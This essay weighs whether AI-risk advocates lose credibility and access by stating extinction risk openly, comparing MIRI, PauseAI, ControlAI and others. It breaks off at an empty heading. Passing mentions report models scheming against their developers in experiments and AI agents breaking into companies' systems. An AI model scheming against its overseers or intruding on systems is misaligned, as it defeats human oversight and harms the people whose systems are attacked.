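# Does Stating AI Extinction Risk Openly Cost Advocates Credibility and Access?

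## Candid and moderated AI risk advocacy: the groups and the measures

Advocates who want governments to restrict advanced AI can tell lawmakers at the outset that the technology could kill everyone, or they can start with something lawmakers already worry about and raise extinction later or never. Candid advocacy means stating extinction risk outright and early, as the main reason for acting. A moderated framing leads with a milder or more familiar concern, whether or not the speaker also fears extinction. Two common kinds are a security framing, which leads with threats such as cyberattacks, terrorism or rival states, and a near-term framing, which leads with present harms such as job loss, discrimination or chatbots that harm children. Advocates disagree about whether candor or moderation hurts them more with the people they need to persuade.

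### Extinction risk and the 2023 statement

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers a future where people survive but permanently lose control. Both worries centre on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress has no ceiling at human ability, that systems far beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. That is a much stronger claim than saying extinction is possible. An advocate can be candid about either, so "candid"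 covers messages of quite different strength.

The weaker claim got its first widely signed one-sentence version in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it read, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a short preamble, the Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it hoped a single sentence would open up discussion. The sentence commits nobody to a policy, which probably made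 it easier for company heads to sign. Advocates of much stronger measures have cited those signatures ever since.

### Three groups that lead with extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the candid groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute began working on making such systems safe. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research, partly because its leaders no longer expected technical solutions in time. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its staff brief policymakers, mostly in the US federal government, and write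 technical papers on how states could carry out and verify a halt. Its leaders published a book for the general public in 2025. MIRI (2025) put its spending for that year at about $7.1 million, and in March 2026 MIRI reported that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

PauseAI is a protest movement that asks for a pause in the development of the most capable AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers do much of the work through national chapters in about a dozen countries. One chapter, PauseAI US, runs its own campaigns, trains constituents to speak to their representatives "plainly and directly" about human extinction, and counts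 194 meetings with lawmakers so far. Its British sister organisation marched through London in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only hundreds.

ControlAI goes to legislators one at a time. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it, as a non-profit company in Britain and a non-profit lobbying organisation in the United States, according to ControlAI's *About Us*. The method, as ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes it, is to write policies aimed at superintelligence and then ask everyone with a part in the democratic process to take a public position on them. Those policies include a ban on developing superintelligence deliberately, a ban on precursors such as automated AI research, and licences for developers of advanced systems. ControlAI's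 *Superintelligent AI*, the group's homepage, opens with the danger of extinction and reports briefings for more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. The organisation is small. In lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the staff numbers 9 to 15 over 2025 and early 2026, with about three people working on British parliamentarians. (The author belongs to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest.)

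### Groups that start somewhere else

The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify as candid or moderated than its well-known sentence on extinction risk suggests. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. The Center describes its mission broadly, as reducing risks to society at large.

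The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, opens its homepage with the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a promise to help ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither mentions extinction. But in its description for search engines, the institute says it works on "extreme risks from transformative technologies", and its X account name contains "xrisk", the usual shorthand for existential risk.

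HIC, a US group that recruits and trains volunteers, is a borderline case. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026. Its ultimate aim is a verifiable international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control" (HIC, 2026). That aim does not mention extinction, but such an agreement would address the danger about as directly as anything MIRI asks for.

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement whose name refers to ecological collapse, clearly belongs among the groups with a near-term framing. On 5 December 2026 it marched to Downing Street with the group Pull The Plug. Mills reported that the marchers wanted urgent regulation of AI and a halt to data centre expansion, on environmental grounds.

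### Three questions in place of two camps

Sorting these organisations into a candid camp and a moderated camp misclassifies several of them, and the candid groups are as hard to classify as the others. The opening lines of ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* say that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words", but they also describe its British supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. The statement that it asks British parliamentarians to sign begins with extinction and moves on to security in the next paragraph. In March 2026 a member of the coalition proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The description of superintelligent AI that ControlAI (2026) quotes from the amendment mentions national security, human oversight and international stability, but not extinction. MIRI has also broadened its focus. In 2026 it launched a daily news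 channel that covers jobs, robots and privacy, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that this coverage may make readers who have never thought about extinction more willing to hear about it.

Three questions separate the cases better. What does the group lead with? If that isn't extinction, does the group disclose any fear of extinction where a lawmaker or journalist could easily find it? Would its policy request, if granted, reduce the risk of extinction?

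| Group | Leads with | Discloses a fear of extinction? | Does its request address extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction | Yes | Yes: an international halt |
| PauseAI | Existential risk | Yes | Yes: a pause until developers can prove safety |
| ControlAI | Extinction, with security wording in Parliament | Yes | Yes: a prohibition, though its UK statement asks for binding regulation |
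| Center for AI Safety | Extinction in the 2023 statement, broader risks in its mission | Yes | The statement names a priority and no measure |
| Future of Life Institute | A "human future" | Yes, as "extreme risks" | In part, through campaigns it funds |
| HIC | AI beyond human control | Not in its main aim | Yes: an agreement not to build such AI |
| Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | Environmental damage | Not in the march's main demands | Only indirectly, by slowing construction |

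What a group leads with shapes the first impression it makes, and message experiments mostly test this. Whether the group discloses its fear of extinction bears on its honesty. A group that states this fear on its website but talks to a senator about cyberattacks is choosing what to emphasize. If it hides the fear, its opponents could expose it. The group's policy request determines whether success would address the risk of extinction. A senator might meet with a group for years and pass every bill it drafts on children's chatbots without addressing that risk.

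Many people who lead with present harms have no unstated fear of extinction. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recalls the Hollywood writers and actors who struck in 2023, in part to stop studios from replacing them with generated scripts and digital replicas, and the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare. The strikers were defending their livelihoods, not softening a message about extinction, so counting their victories as successes for moderated framing would inflate its record. A fair test of moderation as a tactic would look at advocates who do fear extinction and chose to open with something else, though outsiders can seldom identify them with confidence.

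### Credibility, access and accusations of bad faith

Credibility is the degree to which an audience treats a speaker as an honest and competent source on AI. Researchers can measure it in experiments by asking people to rate a speaker after hearing the message. In politics, the closest visible sign is a public endorsement from someone with a reputation to lose. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter published by ControlAI that asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatures are good evidence that senior politicians no longer find the position embarrassing, but weaker evidence of ControlAI's own credibility, since a peer might sign out of respect for Hinton and have no view of the campaigners.

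Access means meetings with, and formal hearings before, people who can make or change policy. Committee witness lists and ministers' published diaries record some of it, and the groups' own tallies supply much of the rest. These tallies are not directly comparable, because PauseAI US counts meetings (194) and ControlAI counts lawmakers (400). The rank of the person met also matters. lgonza credits ControlAI with more than 160 meetings in its British parliamentary campaign but found only about one documented meeting with a minister. Access also does not guarantee that a policy is adopted. The government declined to support the ban that the signatories of the September letter wanted.

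An accusation of bad faith is a claim that a group's motives differ from the ones it gives. In AI policy it takes two main forms. The hidden-agenda charge is that a group's stated concern hides another, for example that it talks about bioweapons because it privately wants to stop AI altogether. The regulatory capture charge is that firms are shaping regulation to benefit themselves when it is meant to restrain them, for example that company chiefs talk about extinction to win rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Either charge can be observed as a public statement with a named accuser, a date and a target. Calling extinction risk science fiction attacks an advocate's judgement rather than their motives, so it belongs under credibility. A raw count of accusations is misleading because opponents rarely accuse little-known groups.

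### Obstacles to a fair comparison

If candid groups had fewer ministerial meetings than moderated ones, the cause might be the word "extinction" or the size of their requests. MIRI wants an international halt, which would require governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies and trust their rivals to do the same. Ministers could reject that request however tactfully an advocate presented it. Even the groups that want to prohibit superintelligence define it differently. ControlAI means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, while Bensinger and colleagues mean AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

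The groups differ just as much in their audiences and resources. PauseAI needs crowds and constituents, ControlAI needs individual legislators, and MIRI divides its effort between officials and the reading public. MIRI spends millions of dollars a year, whereas PauseAI listed a campaign director, a press director and a policy director among the people it would hire if it raised €600,000. US tax law limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities, and MIRI names that status as a constraint on its policy work. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby much more freely.

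Countries differ in how easily a legislator can introduce a bill. A British backbencher can do so with a short speech under the Ten Minute Rule, as Alex Sobel did with the superintelligence ban that the September letter supported. A House of Commons bill may therefore reflect one sympathetic member and a free slot in the timetable, and scoring it as equal to a bill with committee backing in another country would be a mistake.

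Timing may be the most serious difference. MIRI turned to policymakers in 2023, after ChatGPT had made them curious, and ControlAI began its briefings in late 2024. By the autumn of 2026, the news had changed what listeners thought about AI before a meeting began. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the anniversary of MIRI's book, lists an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation-state in the spring and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems in July. A campaign that held most of its meetings after July would look more persuasive than one from 2024, even if both had used the same script.

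There is also a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the groups being compared already differed beforehand. Lawmakers who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply. Advocates select themselves too, since those comfortable saying "extinction" to a minister may be better at it than those who avoid the word.

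The groups are also not independent of one another. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI's American organisation. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes the grant as support for raising public awareness. The institute's executive director also endorses ControlAI on ControlAI's homepage. Because money and endorsements link groups that lead with different concerns, a lawmaker's opinion of one group may well depend on what another did recently.

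## Arguments about the cost of candor and the cost of concealment

Most advocates chose between candor and moderation based on arguments, before there was much evidence. Those arguments depend on guesses about listeners, such as whether they notice evasion and how long they hold a warning that didn't come true against the person who gave it.

### Why candid advocates think concealment fails

Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's 2025 book with Yudkowsky, has made the fullest case for candor. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, he gives four reasons not to hide a fear of extinction behind talk of job loss, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. His essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published a few months before the book, adds anecdotes and a long argument with critics in the comments.

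People are good at noticing evasion. An advocate who considers deepfakes a side issue will tend to argue about them slightly wrongly, because the advocate's reasons for considering them secondary also weaken the argument. The listener decides that the speaker is either confused or hiding something, and looks for advice elsewhere. Soares thinks the size of a request can also reveal evasion. People who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, as California's SB 1047 more or less did, so a politician who reads such a bill looks for another motive.

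Soares also thinks concealment is unnecessary. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and kill everyone, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cites the early praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had yet done so in public. These accounts are good evidence that officials will listen to a blunt message in private, but much weaker evidence that they will act on it.

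The third reason is that rules written for deepfakes or bioweapons leave companies free to race towards superintelligence. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post whose author has since changed some of these views, describes how this could happen. Suppose a government requires that nobody be able to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules or helping to make a pathogen. The companies spend billions complying, then legally carry on building more powerful systems. An advocate who wants to widen the law has to regain the same officials' attention and convince them of a second, much larger danger. The officials also have to forgive the advocate for having had it in mind all along. By then many other people will have accepted the existing rules for the reasons originally given, and they will need persuading too.

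Soares's last reason is lack of time. In 2025, heads of AI companies were talking about systems that would outperform human researchers within one to four years. If they are right, advocates don't have time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. The argument depends on that forecast being right, and a longer timeline would also make early alarm riskier.

MIRI had set out a similar strategy in 2024. Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI's communications manager expected this to reduce most bills on AI extinction to ineffective compromises. In the manager's view, legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI also noted that many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach and almost nobody was being blunt. That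 supports a division of labour in which MIRI can be blunt while others are not. Soares goes further in his essay, asking people throughout AI policy to say what they believe.

Advocates can be candid about the danger without asking for all or nothing. In the same document, MIRI also made a smaller request, that governments and laboratories set up the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to. Soares says an advocate can tell a senator plainly what the danger is and still work with them on whatever they agree about.

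### Whether tactical silence is a lie

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued for candor on moral grounds. They wrote that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably leave people with false ones is lying, whatever your intentions. They were angry about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. By their account, many safety researchers endorsed these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop AI development. They said this was why they had often been told that theirs was a minority view even among people who worried about AI. If they are right, advocates who moderate their message make candid ones look more isolated than they are, and that harm doesn't show up in the moderate advocates' own results.

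The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying". According to the reply, omissions can mislead, but most people wouldn't call them lies, and backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up, complains about readers who insisted that lies of omission aren't lies. One of them had argued that omission must be separate from lying because the courtroom oath has witnesses promise the whole truth as well as the truth.

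The minimum wage comparison seems right to me only for a campaigner who asks for $15 but would admit to wanting $20 if asked. One who denies wanting more than $15 is deceiving people. Most moderated advocacy on AI falls between the two, since lawmakers rarely think to ask a bioweapons specialist about superintelligence.

### Whether lawmakers need information or persuasion

Alfour later devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators, and in 2026 he argued that advocates worry far too much about persuasion. He divides the work into four steps: getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He considers persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else. Most of them, he says, have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He accuses the AI safety community of repeatedly coming up with respectable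 alternatives to telling them, such as technical research or awareness campaigns that leave out extinction.

Critics answered that a lawmaker risks almost nothing by signing a general statement. Passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires legislators who firmly hold the underlying view, and a briefing may not be enough to convince them.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, agrees with Alfour about the missing information. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover", though some of the organisations that mentioned neither may not have been worried about them. But the essay disagrees that telling people once is enough. It cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations,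 among the best persuasion methods known, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour with a minister's chief of staff should therefore achieve almost nothing unless other people independently keep bringing the same message.

The essay also gives an unusually clear example of concealment. Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The draft named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA's head still thinks full bluntness is sometimes a mistake in a first meeting, particularly when an official could adopt a useful measure without accepting the whole argument.

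### Why moderate advocates expect candor to cost more

MIRI says it turned down advice to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians treat as respectable, and to save up status and credibility rather than use them up by sounding strange. That advice is a fair summary of the case for moderation. A narrow bill also gives opponents less to attack, and legislators can vote for it without accepting a frightening premise. Soares concedes some of this. He recalls telling the drafters of SB 1047 that a bill openly about extinction would be less likely to pass, though it would do more for the public conversation.

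A commenter on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* used numbers to defend imperfect laws. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will become dangerous slowly and a 20% chance that it will happen fast. If ordinary regulation works half the time in the slow case and never in the fast one, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A more drastic strategy that works 5% of the time in either case is far worse. The post's author had said that if survival is hard in the world we actually live in, advocates should face that and not hope for a slow version. The commenter replied that nobody knows which world we live in, so advocates should weigh each strategy across both. Anyone who rejects the 40% has to reject one of the inputs, most obviously the claim that ordinary regulation would work half the time.

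*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to the field, makes a different case for opening with present harms. The author accepts that extinction briefings have worked on parliamentarians but thinks they fail to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. A campaign that starts with children's chatbots could still win testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which a government would also need for the most dangerous systems. The author cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of a scandal about what Instagram showed one teenager and became a broad system of regulation. The author admits there is no proof that a narrow AI scandal would widen in the same way.

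A former PauseAI staff member, commenting on Soares's essay, described trying something like this and giving up. They had spent a year hoping that people who joined over other issues would come to worry about extinction, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright drew little attention. One organisation's failure to recruit artists is weak evidence about the method, but it counts against the assumption that milder topics are automatically easier.

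Some people will never accept the extinction argument. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement devoted to it, partly because they thought it would feed AI companies' marketing. They would, however, join a movement about harms that are already visible. An advocate who is candid about extinction loses such people as potential allies, while a more moderate message keeps them, though they may oppose the advocate's larger aim.

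An older fear is that warning people how dangerous AI could be also advertises how powerful it could be. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recalls that the field long preferred closed-door meetings because public attention might set off a race to superintelligence. This objection applies at least as much to warnings about security as to open warnings about extinction. An intelligence agency that hears about AI capable of breaking into anything may want to get it first. A warning that nobody could control the system gives the agency less reason to want it.

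### The false-alarm argument

Suppose dangerous AI is still twenty years away. After five years of warnings, the public has seen useful products and some ordinary harms, but no deaths from superintelligence. Politicians who endorsed the warnings look foolish next to people who talked about jobs and discrimination. Candid advocates would have lost their credibility by the time they needed it most.

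If AI visibly improves every year, early alarm could look less silly. Campaigners against nuclear war also held public attention for decades without a nuclear war. But people who enjoy a technology and see no disaster may conclude that it is safe.

*How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that the stigma on false alarms is a mistake. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, a lookout should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1%, accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A good lookout will therefore be wrong most of the time, so the essay recommends scoring people's whole record of predictions instead of mocking each wrong one.

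A commenter pointed out that the neighbours also lose something by responding. If turning out is a tenth as bad for them as losing what the wolf would take, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, an honest warning is worth giving but not worth acting on, and after enough of these warnings the neighbours will stay in bed when the wolf comes. There is a similar gap with AI, because an advocate loses little by giving a warning, whereas a halt to AI development would cost governments and companies a fortune. Listeners can reasonably ask for a higher probability before acting than the advocate needed to speak, although they would also lose everything if the warning were true.

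A warning's accuracy is hard to judge when it has no date. A commenter on MIRI's strategy, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, complained that the institute's researchers rarely predict anything that would happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. Another reader replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third answered that those scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Sceptical listeners will give an undated warning less weight because the speaker can never be plainly wrong.

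### Objections to Soares's essay

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, objected to the advice to talk as if the danger were obvious. He argued that when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they feel less free to disagree. He would state the concern plainly and mark which parts are harder to accept. Soares replied that by courage he meant the content of the message, naming the main problem in plain words, and that an advocate can do this politely and with attention to what the listener already believes. With that clarified, the two nearly agree on manner. They still disagree about the dinner, which Shlegeris took as evidence of which beliefs go over well, not of how boldly to state them.

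Several readers said they don't hold the view Soares wants people to voice. Some put the chance of catastrophe nearer 25% than 90%. Soares answered that the two groups agree on the most important point, that companies are recklessly building something they don't understand, and that an official who hears only a debate about percentages will learn nothing useful. One reader with a lower estimate didn't accept even that much, arguing that a badly designed stop could make things worse. The reader compared this to Iranian leftists, who were right that the Shah's regime should end but then got something they hadn't wanted. When pressed, the same reader agreed that people with such doubts often forget to mention that they would prefer nobody to build the technology at all, and promised to say so more often.

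Others work on modest measures without hiding their broader views. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris says that he focuses on safety measures AI companies might adopt on a small budget, and that he doesn't necessarily disagree with people who want radical change. Because he says this publicly, opponents have no hidden view to expose.

Another reader worried that when advocates talk about probability, people hear them arguing that a tiny chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention. Many people have learned to ignore that argument because so many causes can make it. Soares agreed, and blamed advocates who believe the danger is large but retreat to "even if the chance is small" because it sounds more modest. He also claimed that almost nobody who had studied the question thought the chance was small. When readers named informed sceptics who put it around 1%,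 he allowed that there were exceptions.

One reader found the book endorsements only moderately convincing as evidence, since publishers and authors work hard to collect good ones. Shlegeris thought that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates deserved part of the credit for the change since. A reader who had worked on a report for government that year remembered strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This reader agreed with Soares about 2025 and with his opponents about 2023. That may well be right, since candor can do advocates less harm as their audience changes.

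Looking sincere helps advocates, but past some point further proof of sincerity loses them more goodwill than it gains. Soares's replies don't fully solve this problem with the argument from consistency. He says that people doubt a large fear when it comes with a small request. One commenter extended this reasoning, saying that the public will also doubt advocates who believe AI developers are endangering every child alive but won't call them evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that such language made him less willing to talk to the people who used it. Another reader noted that activists who glue themselves to roads also prove their sincerity, without obviously winning support for climate policy.

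### A small model of the choice

A little algebra shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a candid message wins over a share *a* of listeners, and each of them is worth *V* to the advocate. A moderated message wins a larger share *b*, but each listener is worth only *sV*, where *s* is a fraction, because they support something weaker. There is also a chance *d* that they discover the concealed fear, which does damage *L* per listener. Moderation is the better choice when

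*b*(*sV* − *dL*) > *aV*

or, rearranged, when

*dL* < *V*(*s* − *a*/*b*).

With the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.6, *V* = 1 and *s* = 0.6, candor is worth 0.3 and moderation is worth 0.36 if nobody finds out. Moderation stops being better once the expected loss from exposure, *dL*, reaches 0.1. If exposure does damage of 0.5, the threshold is a 20% chance of exposure.

The result is very sensitive to *s*. At 0.5, moderation has no advantage even when exposure is impossible, because it wins twice as many people, each worth half as much. Soares puts *s* close to zero because he thinks a law about deepfakes does nothing to stop superintelligence. The founder who wants to start with present harms puts it much higher, because the same inspectors and reporting rules could serve both purposes. Much of the dispute about messaging comes from disagreement about how useful partial regulation would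 be.

Anton Leicht, in *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on AI politics, warns that "transparent political opportunism" can hurt AI policy with both American parties, which bears on *d* and *L*. Leicht imagines officials meeting an expert in AI security and recognizing him as Saul, the head of AI safety they have known for years. Saul needs a good explanation of how AI security differs from AI safety, and it can't be that Republicans like the word "security". Policy circles are small, so the chance of recognition in a case like this is probably high. Both the chance of discovery and the damage from it are much lower for a group that has always published its wider fears, because those fears would surprise nobody.

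Groups that are candid about AI risk can still be accused of astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Leicht opposes strategic efforts to build a popular AI safety movement because such accusations could discredit people who joined sincerely. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for the public, replied that no small group in San Francisco has the right to decide who hears about a threat to their families. Leicht answered that anyone may take part, and that the objection was to coordinating and incubating the movement from above.

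The model leaves out the harm done by a false alarm, which counts mainly against candor. If that harm averages 0.06 per listener, another invented figure, candor is worth 0.24 instead of 0.3, and moderation is worth more until the chance of exposure reaches 40%. The model also treats every listener as equally useful. In a legislature, a weak bill with 60% support can pass, but a strong one with 30% support can't, at least until some event persuades the rest.

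### What each side predicts

Advocates have often interpreted the same event in opposite ways. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, some of Soares's friends heard a dismissive joke and thought it was a bad sign, while Soares thought it was a good sign because Cruz was at least discussing the main danger. Predictions made in advance leave less room for conflicting interpretations. In 2024, for example, MIRI accepted that policymakers might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while, but expected its reputation for straight talk to survive. The table applies the two sets of arguments to all three measures.

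| Measure | If the case for candor is right | If the case for moderation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Candid groups may lose some invitations early, then get repeat meetings and reach more senior officials | Candid groups meet sympathetic backbenchers, while moderated groups get the ministers and help draft the laws |
| Credibility | Private praise turns into public endorsement, and moderated advocates lose trust when they raise extinction later | Endorsements stay private, and trust in candid speakers falls with each year that passes without a disaster |
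| Accusations | Critics call candid groups extreme but seldom deceptive, and make the hidden-agenda charge against moderated ones | Critics accuse candid groups of alarmism or of helping AI companies with their marketing, and mostly leave moderated groups alone |

A group that first moderated its message and later changed it would be an especially useful test. If the group talked to an official about bioweapons one year and superintelligence the next, Soares would expect the official to feel misled, while advocates of moderation would expect the earlier work to have made the official more willing to listen.

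## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers on extinction risk

ControlAI began with short campaigns on the 2023 Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes, in which extinction was one theme among several. Since the autumn of 2024, its staff have told legislators about extinction in person, under a strategy they call the Direct Institutional Plan. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the same officials heard both messages, so we can't learn from the change how people react when an advocate discloses a larger fear late. But ControlAI's detailed published figures on its meetings show what happens when a stranger raises extinction with a politician who has barely thought about AI.

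### From cold email to parliamentary action

According to lgonza, the campaign has five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign a statement, a public statement by the lawmaker, and action in Parliament.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British work, first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails to the rest worked better than expected. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* links this to how little help lawmakers have. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. In the first round of meetings, between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians knew AI only slightly, usually from asking a chatbot for help with simple tasks. They valued having 45 minutes to ask basic questions, and several mentioned that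 technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Repeated reminders annoyed nobody, and some lawmakers were grateful for them.

The briefers rely on other people's authority when they raise extinction risk. García Martínez expects that lawmakers told only that AI could wipe out humanity would ask "How so?", which a policy adviser from a small organisation isn't well placed to answer. So the briefers hand over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Some lawmakers remark that even Bill Gates is there. The briefers then explain what might be worrying these people. Developers train AI systems on data and don't write their behaviour line by line, so nobody fully understands how the systems work, and in some experiments models have schemed against their developers. The briefings are therefore a poor measure of ControlAI's own credibility,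 because a lawmaker who is convinced has mostly trusted Hinton, Bengio and the company heads.

Some lawmakers suspect the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. The briefers answer that independent scientists also signed the warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. Other lawmakers and staff have too little experience with AI to find the warning believable. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that became too dangerous.

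By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that a lawmaker's party made much less difference than expected, and that a background in computer science or a child working in technology mattered more. García Martínez warns that advocates who change their message to please one party will lose people's trust once the inconsistency becomes obvious. This warning agrees with Soares's view of evasion, though García Martínez didn't try a milder message on a similar group of lawmakers. After a parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what one person could do about the threat, García Martínez started bringing up next steps earlier.

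When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but kept the word because the experts had used it. By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed, though nobody knows how many would have signed a version without the word. García Martínez concludes that advocates should ask how many people a piece of advice comes from, and demand far more evidence before giving up a central message than a minor one.

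Fewer lawmakers have taken the fourth step. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings. Even if each came from a different signatory, only 16% of signatories would have made one. Some of the statements are strong. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary writing for the defence think tank RUSI, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that "could extinguish humanity", and that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

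### What the signatories agreed to

The British statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A lawmaker could sign that while thinking the experts were mistaken. In the second, the signatories praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, then make a firm claim of their own, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The word "would" rules out a superintelligence that turns out well. In the third, they ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise, so a Labour MP could sign to support party policy and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government. Signatories don't have to support a ban or hold any view on how likely extinction is.

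The statement therefore mentions extinction openly at the start, but the claim signatories make in their own voice is about security. The signatures show that lawmakers will sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but they are weaker evidence that lawmakers will assert the danger themselves.

By the summer of 2026, the press could describe the campaign almost entirely in terms of security. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) presented it as an effort to get the government to recognise superintelligence as such a threat. Luciana Berger, the peer leading that effort, spoke first about Britain's reliance on American and Chinese models and then about an existential risk.

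The German version, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, cites the same kinds of experts and calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority. But it goes further than the British one, because it asks for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. (In April 2026 the text still named Canada as the country that should negotiate this, apparently a leftover from the Canadian campaign.)

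### Checking the British numbers

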